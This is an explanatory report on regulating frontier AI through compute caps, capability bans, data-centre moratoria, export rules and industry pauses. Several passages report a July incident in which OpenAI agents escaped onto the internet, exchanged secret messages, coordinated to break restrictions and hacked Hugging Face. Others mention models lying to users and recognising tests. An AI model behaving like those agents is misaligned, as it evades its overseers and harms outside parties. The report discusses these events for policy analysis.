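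The third column assumes that capability depends only on training compute and the quality of the methods. The last column matters more for enforcement, because a run of 10²² FLOP takes a week on a cluster that nobody monitors. If the drafters' assumption holds, about four years from now anyone with $500,000 of chips could train a system as capable as those the treaty forbids at today's ceiling.

The 60-fold estimate is probably too high for a long-run trend. A LessWrong commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could easily improve on them. But even a one-off improvement matters to a regulator. If the first dangerous model is wasteful, a ceiling set just below its compute will be far too high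 to restrict the efficient models that follow.

A low ceiling on training compute provides some protection, because developers have to make training more efficient before they can reach the frontier again. If efficiency improves threefold a year, each tenfold cut in the ceiling delays them by about two years, or by one year if efficiency improves tenfold.

A cap on compute would also stop the larger of two sources of growth, if the estimate that methods improve threefold a year is right. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Together, the two are equivalent to a fifteenfold annual increase in compute. If a cap stopped the growth in compute and changed nothing else, about 40% of the progress, measured in powers of ten, would continue. After the initial setback, a compute cap alone would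 therefore slow progress without stopping it.

Limiting compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to improve their methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by University of Chicago researchers and published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from small versions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but at 10¹⁶ FLOP it might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

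Both findings are encouraging for supporters of a cap, but neither justifies leaving it unchanged. An H100 performs 10¹⁶ operations in well under a minute, so results at that scale are more relevant to home computers than to runs a hundred million times larger. Researchers have also had little reason to look for methods that work best on small compute budgets, because they could get larger ones, but a cap would give them a strong reason to do so.

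### Moving the ceiling

The obvious fix is to lower the ceiling as methods improve. With threefold progress each year, holding the permitted capability constant would mean lowering the ceiling from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years. A training run of that size takes three days on 16 H100s. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would also have to shrink. The treaty's drafters mention eight chips as a possible next step, but they expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. If progress continued for long enough, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

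Someone also has to decide when to lower the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel, which would lower it when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. They reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, but think broad tests could help calibrate the threshold.

The panel would need a common scale, since developers abandon old tests as soon as their models do well on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They estimated each model's capability and each test's difficulty so that a model scores about 50% when the two are equal. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Their estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

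A single overall score doesn't show a model's particular strengths. Anthropic's models did better on a programming test than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test involving images. A model with a modest overall score could therefore be unusually good at the specific task a regulator is worried about.

Lowering the ceiling quickly also has drawbacks. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A company could start planning a lawful training run and find it forbidden a month later. That uncertainty may be tolerable given the size of the danger, but the power to make such changes gives one official a great deal of control over an industry.

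### Getting round the count

Developers can also obtain a more capable model without doing much more training themselves. Pistillo and Villalobos found that training a small model on the outputs of a larger one can cut the compute needed by up to about tenfold. Under the draft treaty, large models from before the agreement would remain available for this purpose. A small model trained on their outputs with 10²³ FLOP, well inside the permitted range, might then match one that would otherwise have needed 10²⁴ FLOP.

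Inspectors could look for the outputs of teacher models in the training data of any run above 10²² FLOP, and the technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques. Both measures would hurt companies that use distillation to make cheap models for harmless jobs, and neither would affect runs too small to need approval. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would be hard to apply, though it seems fairer, because the internet now contains so much AI-written text that almost every new model has a teacher of some kind. Officials would have to distinguish accidental copying from deliberate distillation and exclude it from the count.

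Compute used after training is even harder to cap, and the price of using it is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on demanding tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a result that now costs 10,000 times the usual amount would cost today's usual amount in four to six years. Part of the fall comes from better chips and more efficient methods, which the draft treaty would restrict, so prices would probably fall more slowly under it.

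*The Closing Window* argues that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs on a very large amount of hardware, that hardware will probably be in facilities that inspectors already monitor. Checking what people use the hardware for would somewhat reduce privacy for every business that rents computing power, and would not work for a model that is dangerous even when it runs on a few chips.

The cluster limit has a different weakness, which is that developers might split a training run across clusters too small to need monitoring. They normally train a large model in one place because the chips exchange data constantly, but researchers are developing methods that let separate clusters combine their results less often. A hundred such clusters of 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million. Together they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week with perfect efficiency, or in ten weeks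 at a tenth of that efficiency. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take them nearly 19 years even with perfect efficiency, so distributed training threatens a low compute ceiling much more than a high one.

Such a project would break the draft treaty, but it would be hard to find. The treaty also limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster, which restricts the size of model each site can train. *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the permitted cluster size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. A lower limit would require inspecting many university departments and small firms. Internet providers would have to monitor their customers, and a competent state might still disguise the traffic.

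### Limits on research and publication

If people keep improving the methods, every ceiling eventually fails. Article VIII of the draft treaty therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
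- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would classify each restricted activity as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled activities could continue under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

The drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but defend it here as necessary. A single discovery can bring years' worth of progress at once, giving regulators less warning than steady progress would. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a developer can use a better training method in its next run, whereas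 a better chip must first be manufactured.

American law provides uncomfortable precedents for restricting research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, including a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Until 1996, export controls treated cryptography as a weapon. The research that MIRI wants to restrict is much more widely known than bomb design was in 1946, and far more businesses depend on it.

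The number of people affected depends on how far officials go. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some technical knowledge of AI. Officials could interview the most important researchers and track where they work. They could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. But a few people working on an entirely different approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

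The boundary between general and specific research is likely to cause constant disputes. A hospital's researchers might discover a way to train a diagnostic model on fewer scans, and the same technique might work for a general-purpose model. The problem is worse if, as Epoch AI suggests, better data accounts for most of the recent progress. MIRI's draft counts selecting and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models, so a serious ban on improvements might have to cover a publisher that hires experts to write exam questions and solutions. Limits on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

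The longer a cap has to last, the more it needs limits on research. For a two-year cap, regulators could leave research alone and set the ceiling lower at the start, by a factor of nine if methods improve threefold a year or a hundred if they improve tenfold. This would be crude and stop some harmless models, but it would avoid policing what scientists write. For a cap that has to last decades, as MIRI wants, no starting margin is large enough. The rest of the plan then depends on the research limits, which are also the part least likely to be enforced successfully.

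### Stopping data centres

Governments can also restrict the hardware itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 25 March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide. The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware, whatever its stated purpose.

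The moratorium would continue until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products as safe and effective before their release. They would also have to ensure that workers share in the economic gains and include policies to prevent AI from displacing them. Under these laws, new data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. The data centres would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

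This list would seem odd to someone mainly concerned about loss of control. Only product approval deals directly with dangerous models, and it is required before release rather than before training, so a company could still train such a model and use it internally. Congress would have to keep the moratorium even if electricity prices were the only problem left unsolved, but it might also be tempted to declare success after fixing electricity prices and doing little about superintelligence. The list's breadth does help politically, because it gives trade unions, environmental groups and local residents a reason to support the same bill.

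The bill also doesn't ban any particular model. Companies could keep training in the data centres they already have, and could use a larger share of their chips for training. Based on Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's hardware, even a 20-megawatt site could power about 18,000 H100s, enough to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about six days. But the moratorium would prevent growth. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is increasing 2.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, and American developers would soon have nowhere in the United States to put new chips. The bill would therefore limit the creation of new models indirectly, with little effect on the next model and a much larger effect on models several years away.

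American companies would want to build abroad, so the bill would ban the export of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country is likely to have such a complete set of laws soon, so the ban would affect America's allies as much as its rivals. It could slow AI development worldwide for as long as other countries depended on American technology, but it would also give them a powerful incentive to end that dependence.

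### Chip rules that restrain only rivals

The American government already uses chips to limit what others can build. For years its export controls have restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to close this gap. BIS states openly that it wants to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models. (The rule calls them "Super Intelligence" models, but only because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout.)

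Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power, which works out at about 758 H100s. Running at 35% of their peak speed, that many chips would take about six weeks to reach the ceiling on training compute in MIRI's draft treaty, nearly five months to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and more than a century to train one the size of GPT-6 Astra. Linked data centres count as one, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

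For a Chinese developer without enough chips at home, the rule works much like a compute cap, although the developer may still legally train a model of any size if it can find the hardware, and BIS may grant a licence. The level of restriction does not depend on how dangerous the models are. In January, BIS had made it easier to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes.

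A rule of this kind is a flawed way to reduce the risk from AI in general, because it does nothing to delay the first dangerous system if that system is American. American companies train the most capable models and remain free to train larger ones. The best argument for the rule is that a longer lead would let the United States slow down without losing its position. That works only if American companies or their government use the lead to be more cautious, which the rule does not require.

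The checks could still help to enforce a general compute cap later, because exporters and data centres now have to find out who ultimately controls their customers, and officials would need the same information. But the Chinese government has good reason to see the rule as an attempt to keep China behind, and to put more money into its own chip industry. A compute cap is enforceable largely because so few companies can make the chips, and every new supplier outside that group would make it harder to impose a cap on anyone.

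## Bans defined by what a system can do

Governments could ban AI systems based on what they can do, rather than how much compute was used to train them. A compute cap stops some harmless large models and, as methods improve, allows some dangerous small ones. A ban on building systems able to take power away from people would let hospitals keep their diagnostic tools and banks keep their fraud detectors. Better algorithms would not weaken this ban, because it would apply however little compute a system took to train.

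Politicians who propose these bans usually also praise ordinary AI. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind a British bill, said that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine, but that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### The 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence, the best-known call for a capability ban. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

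More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. People who disagree about so much could agree on it partly because it doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to measure consensus or buy-in, which a legislature would have to decide.

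The two conditions make this a moratorium rather than relinquishment, but they would be hard to meet. Scientists would have to agree that something nobody has built would be safe. Even if they did, the public could refuse, for example because people didn't want machines to replace them at work.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed the moratorium on data centres, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

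The sponsors' main evidence was the July incident involving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, more than 1,000 agents found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios adds that the agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment and told each other that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

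The ban itself would be permanent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

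The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up rules and a review process. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.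 The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The pause would affect companies sooner than the ban would, and its length would depend on the administration in office. A president who disliked the department could leave it unstaffed, which would prolong the pause, or end the pause quickly with weak rules.

Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and doesn't want anyone to take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the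 sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The day before, President Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

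### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft is much more detailed than the American sponsors' summary, and it approaches the problem of definition differently.

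ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* doesn't mention intelligence in its definition of superintelligence. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft then regulates three kinds of precursor, which are things that a developer would probably need or achieve on the way to such a system:

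- **Resources**, which initially means compute. Major suppliers would have to record who gets it, how much, and for what purpose as far as they know. There is no ceiling.
- **Skills**, meaning the ability to hack into computer systems, manipulate people into serious harm, acquire money, or develop dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the system can use it with no meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the behaviour during training.
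- **Accelerants**, which initially means automated AI research. Anyone who intentionally worked on it would commit a crime.

A person could go to prison for life for developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, and the same maximum would apply to work on accelerants. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Good intentions and voluntary safety policies would be no defence to a charge of intentional development. The ban would also bind the government, so the armed forces could not build an autonomous hacking system that a company was forbidden to build.

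Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely pass, for lack of time and government support. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter supporting the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first debate on its principles, for 13 November.

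*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is considering narrower measures against threats to national security. In 2024 the government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Pressure from MPs has continued. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes plans for a debate on 19 November in which Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence" and use its G20 presidency to seek international rules.

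### Testing the definitions

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence don't all want to ban the same thing. Sobel himself has proposed two legal definitions. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the other, from his amendment to a different bill. The table compares these definitions with the American ones and the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty. The last column concerns a system that is as capable as people but no more so.

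| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Does human-level ability suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Far better than all humans at essentially every cognitive task | No |
| Sanders's post on X, 3 September | Smarter than any human, and able to operate beyond human control | No |
| American bill, sponsors' summary | At least equal to humans in a broad range of domains or tasks, or able to disempower humanity | Yes |
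| British bill | Able to damage national security seriously by defeating the authorities | Only if it can do that |
| Sobel's amendment | Able to compromise national security by itself, escape oversight and upend international stability | Only if it can do all three |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Only if it can do that |

The word "match" matters a great deal, because most researchers would call a system AGI if it matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, the definition in the sponsors' summary may already cover a commercial product, although Sanders described the target that day as something smarter than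 any human.

A model that can prove famous theorems but fails at ordinary office tasks, such as reconciling accounts or planning a product launch, isn't superintelligent by the statement's definition, which requires it to excel at almost everything. Whether it counts under the American bill depends on what "a broad range" means and which humans the model has to match. Mathematics is one domain but contains thousands of tasks. The model might also outperform an average adult at law exams, translation and chemistry, but outperform the best specialist in each field only at mathematics. American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid, so a law with a 20-year sentence would need a much more exact test.

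The bill also covers systems that someone could *easily* modify to reach the forbidden level. If a month of further training would enable the theorem prover to do office work, it was arguably illegal even before that training, but its developer might have to do the training to find out.

A definition based on breadth would miss a system that was superb at AI research and poor at everything else, even though such a system might design a much more dangerous successor. The British draft covers this case with its ban on automated AI research, but the ban applies only when nobody has specified or approved the system's goals and methods before each important stage. An engineer who approved every stage without understanding it might therefore keep the project legal. Under the rules on precursor skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement explicitly doesn't count, and the same should be true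 under the rule on research.

A team of weaker agents raises the question of what counts as one system. Suppose no single agent could break into a power grid, but a thousand could by dividing up the work. An inspector who tested the agents one at a time would approve them all. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission, suggests that this is a practical problem. The British definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a team. The part of the American definition about disempowering humanity may also include teams, since it refers to "AI systems" in the plural.

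If a team of agents counts, however, a model could be legal in a firm that runs ten copies and illegal in one that runs ten thousand. The customer who assembles the team might be the one who breaks the law, which means the law would regulate use as well as creation. A developer could be held responsible under the "easily modified" wording if its agents were simple to combine, but most agents are, because companies design them to work with other software. A better way to limit creation would be to test each new model in large groups, with good tools, before deciding whether it is below the line. Testers can't try every possible group, so they would need to leave a margin for arrangements they hadn't thought of.

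If the capacity to deceive humans is enough to make a system illegal, the American bill would ban most of the AI that people use today. Any good chatbot can bluff at poker or write a convincing fraudulent email, and models sometimes lie to their users without being asked to. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the sponsors' plan to have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests that developers could repair some models instead of destroying them. But nobody knows how to remove the ability to deceive from a model that understands what people believe. The bill therefore needs to specify a level of deception rather than ban the ability itself.

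The British draft defines manipulation more narrowly. It counts only if the system can lead people to do things that foreseeably cause serious harm, and speech and opinions protected by human rights law are excluded. An existing model wouldn't be illegal for having such a skill, because the draft focuses on whether developers *improve* it. This creates a different difficulty, since a model that is generally more capable will probably also be better at hacking, persuasion and making money. The draft even directs ministers to regulate harmless abilities that could transfer to the dangerous ones. Programming is an obvious example, because people who write software well can also learn to attack it.

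If a developer's work led to a meaningful improvement in one of these skills, the court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped or taken more care. Even so, the bill could restrict most progress at the frontier, including progress with obvious commercial value. For example, many companies would like to sell a system that can run a profitable business by itself, but such a system is close to the draft's description of one that can acquire money.

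### Signs that come early enough

Even with better definitions, the main problem would remain that developers find out what a system can do only after training it, while a ban on creation has to stop them before then. Punishment afterwards could deter a developer who expected to exceed the limit, but not one who expected to stay within it. It would also be least effective in the worst case, because a company that had built a system able to overthrow the government would have little reason to fear a fine. Officials sent to supervise the system's destruction might also arrive too late.

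Under these bills, as under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors also cannot safely test the most important capability directly. They have to measure simpler skills and judge what the model could do by combining them.

Other areas of law have solved a similar problem with a substitute that is easier to measure. A House of Lords debate in January 2026 on a moratorium on superintelligent AI included a comparison with the limit on embryo research (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In 1984, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At the time, no laboratory could keep one alive for nearly that long. The committee was concerned about an embryo's moral status, which no instrument can measure, but the limit it proposed depends on the embryo's age in days, which any laboratory can track.

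The precedent supports setting a limit before the science reaches it. But embryos develop on roughly the same schedule, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less effort. Any proxy for capability will therefore need regular revision. There are three main candidates for this proxy.

Developers already save copies of a model at intervals during training, so inspectors could test these copies for precursors to dangerous skills and stop the run if a score passed a set limit. That limit has to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose regulators decided that a time horizon of 200 hours on METR's software tasks was too dangerous. Time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, so a limit of 50 hours, two doublings lower, would give about seven months' warning. But public models already reach up to 27 hours, and at the same pace developers would hit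 the 50-hour limit in a little over three months. A larger safety margin means an earlier halt, and a better test wouldn't remove that tradeoff.

These figures describe a series of models, and one unusually large training run could pass both levels if nobody tested it along the way. Tests of a half-finished model can mislead, because post-training may bring out abilities that the base model doesn't show. Inspectors would have to give each copy some post-training and good tools before testing it. Even then, a low score might mean only that the testers had used the wrong prompts or that the model had recognised the test.

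The British draft includes a useful safeguard against developers who train their models to pass the tests. Inspectors could test a system without the company watching, and the company could not keep the details of the tests. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, an American bill from 2025, S. 2938, would also create a programme of classified tests, run by the Department of Energy. The department would help Congress evaluate the danger of superintelligence and propose options for oversight, but the bill would not ban superintelligence. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, which a leading AI company could easily afford if the fine stayed near the minimum.

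**Compute as a trigger.** MIRI's draft treaty already uses compute as a trigger. A court can establish how much compute a training run used without deciding how intelligent the resulting system is. But officials can infer very little from compute about which skills a model will have, so it works better for choosing which projects to inspect than for defining the crime. If the threshold is set too low, a harmless project would face some delay and paperwork under an inspection rule, but would have to end under a ban.

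Lawmakers could also put the burden of proof on developers by requiring them to show in advance that a planned system would stay below the capability limit. Developers know the most about the system and have the most to gain from building it. The American bill's requirement to submit plans before development could work this way, but only if the department can reject a plan. If the department can only block public release, a company could still train a forbidden system and use it internally.

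The standard of proof would determine how strict this rule is. Nobody can prove today that a much larger model will lack a given ability, so requiring near certainty would effectively ban new frontier models. If officials accepted a developer's best guess, they would approve almost everything. The developer also chooses which evidence to present, so the department would need its own experts and the power to run its own tests.

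Under the British draft, anyone partly responsible for a company's offence counts as having committed it too, unless they can show that they didn't intend to take part in such work, couldn't reasonably have known that they were, and took every reasonable step to avoid it. This gives engineers a strong reason to ask questions, but also a reason to hide an alarming test result if they fear a life sentence. ControlAI anticipated this, and the draft would require the government to protect whistleblowers and people who report their own accidents.

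These repairs work best together, because each makes up for a weakness in the others. The amount of compute could determine which developers need permission to train a model. To get permission, a developer would have to forecast the model's scores on tests of dangerous skills and show that they would stay below the limits. Inspectors would then test the model during training, and stop the run if a score passed its limit or rose much faster than forecast. An inaccurate forecast would itself be a warning that the developer didn't understand what it was building.

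Such rules would be closer to licensing than to the simple prohibition that the 2025 statement calls for, and most of the AI systems they stopped would not be superintelligent. The dangerous level of capability is uncertain and the limit has to be set below it, so supporters of a capability ban would have to accept some of the overreach that makes compute caps unattractive.

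## Pauses and speed limits

A pause restricts when developers may build AI systems, whereas compute caps and capability bans restrict which systems they may build. Supporters of a pause can therefore put off deciding which systems are too dangerous, at least until the pause has to end.

A fixed-length pause ends on a set date, so everyone can tell when it is over, but the date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. A pause triggered by a finding starts when something goes wrong, such as a failed safety test, and ends when the developer has fixed it. This ties the delay to the danger, but the company that loses money by waiting is usually the one that decides whether the problem is fixed. With pacing, a company keeps working but trains its next model later than it could, or does without a method that would speed up the work. Outsiders can hardly distinguish this from ordinary slowness.

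### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use that time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

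No leading developer announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, a few months later, and it released its first model that November.

No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months, but rivals were working on such models throughout, so nobody had complied. Outsiders couldn't have checked compliance. OpenAI hadn't published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so other companies didn't know exactly what the limit was.

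### How the companies' position changed in 2026

Similar requests later came from inside the industry. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

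Favaro and Clark set demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop, each with proof that the others had, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark thought that one company stopping alone would achieve much less and would mainly change who was in the lead. They also warned that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A satellite can spot a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

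On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this shook even Altman, a leading advocate of faster AI development. He said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to strengthen its defences.

A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a saved copy of the public list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google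 and 62 at Meta. By early August, the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

Some signatories run the research they wanted to be able to slow. SmarterX lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's cofounder Shane Legg and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the statement as companies. But the statement calls only for the means to slow down, so people could sign it while disagreeing about whether to use them.

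On 6 September, Pachocki went further, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported the same day that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

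Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* later that month. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access inside each company, joint control of the pace of AI by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China alongside continued export controls. Anthropic took the first step by itself. In Part 2, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

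Other executives have offered more conditional support or been openly hostile. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has objected to slowing AI since at least 2017, when he said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnoses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang thought developers should work in the open if they want AI to be safe.

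Zuckerberg's argument about the harm done by delay has more force against a general halt than against a limit that exempts medical and driving systems. Huang's argument is partly a warning about motives, because a leading company benefits if its competitors have to slow down too. That suspicion is reasonable, but Huang also has a motive, since a slowdown would make the chips Nvidia sells less valuable.

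### What the companies actually delayed

So far the companies have delayed much less than they have discussed.

| Company and date | Kind of limit | What it delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pause triggered by a finding | Training of its own models | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delay until a condition is met | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
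| Anthropic, announced 30 November 2026 | Pacing | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model |

Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had taken steps to pause training too. Anthropic later delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, which it said was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

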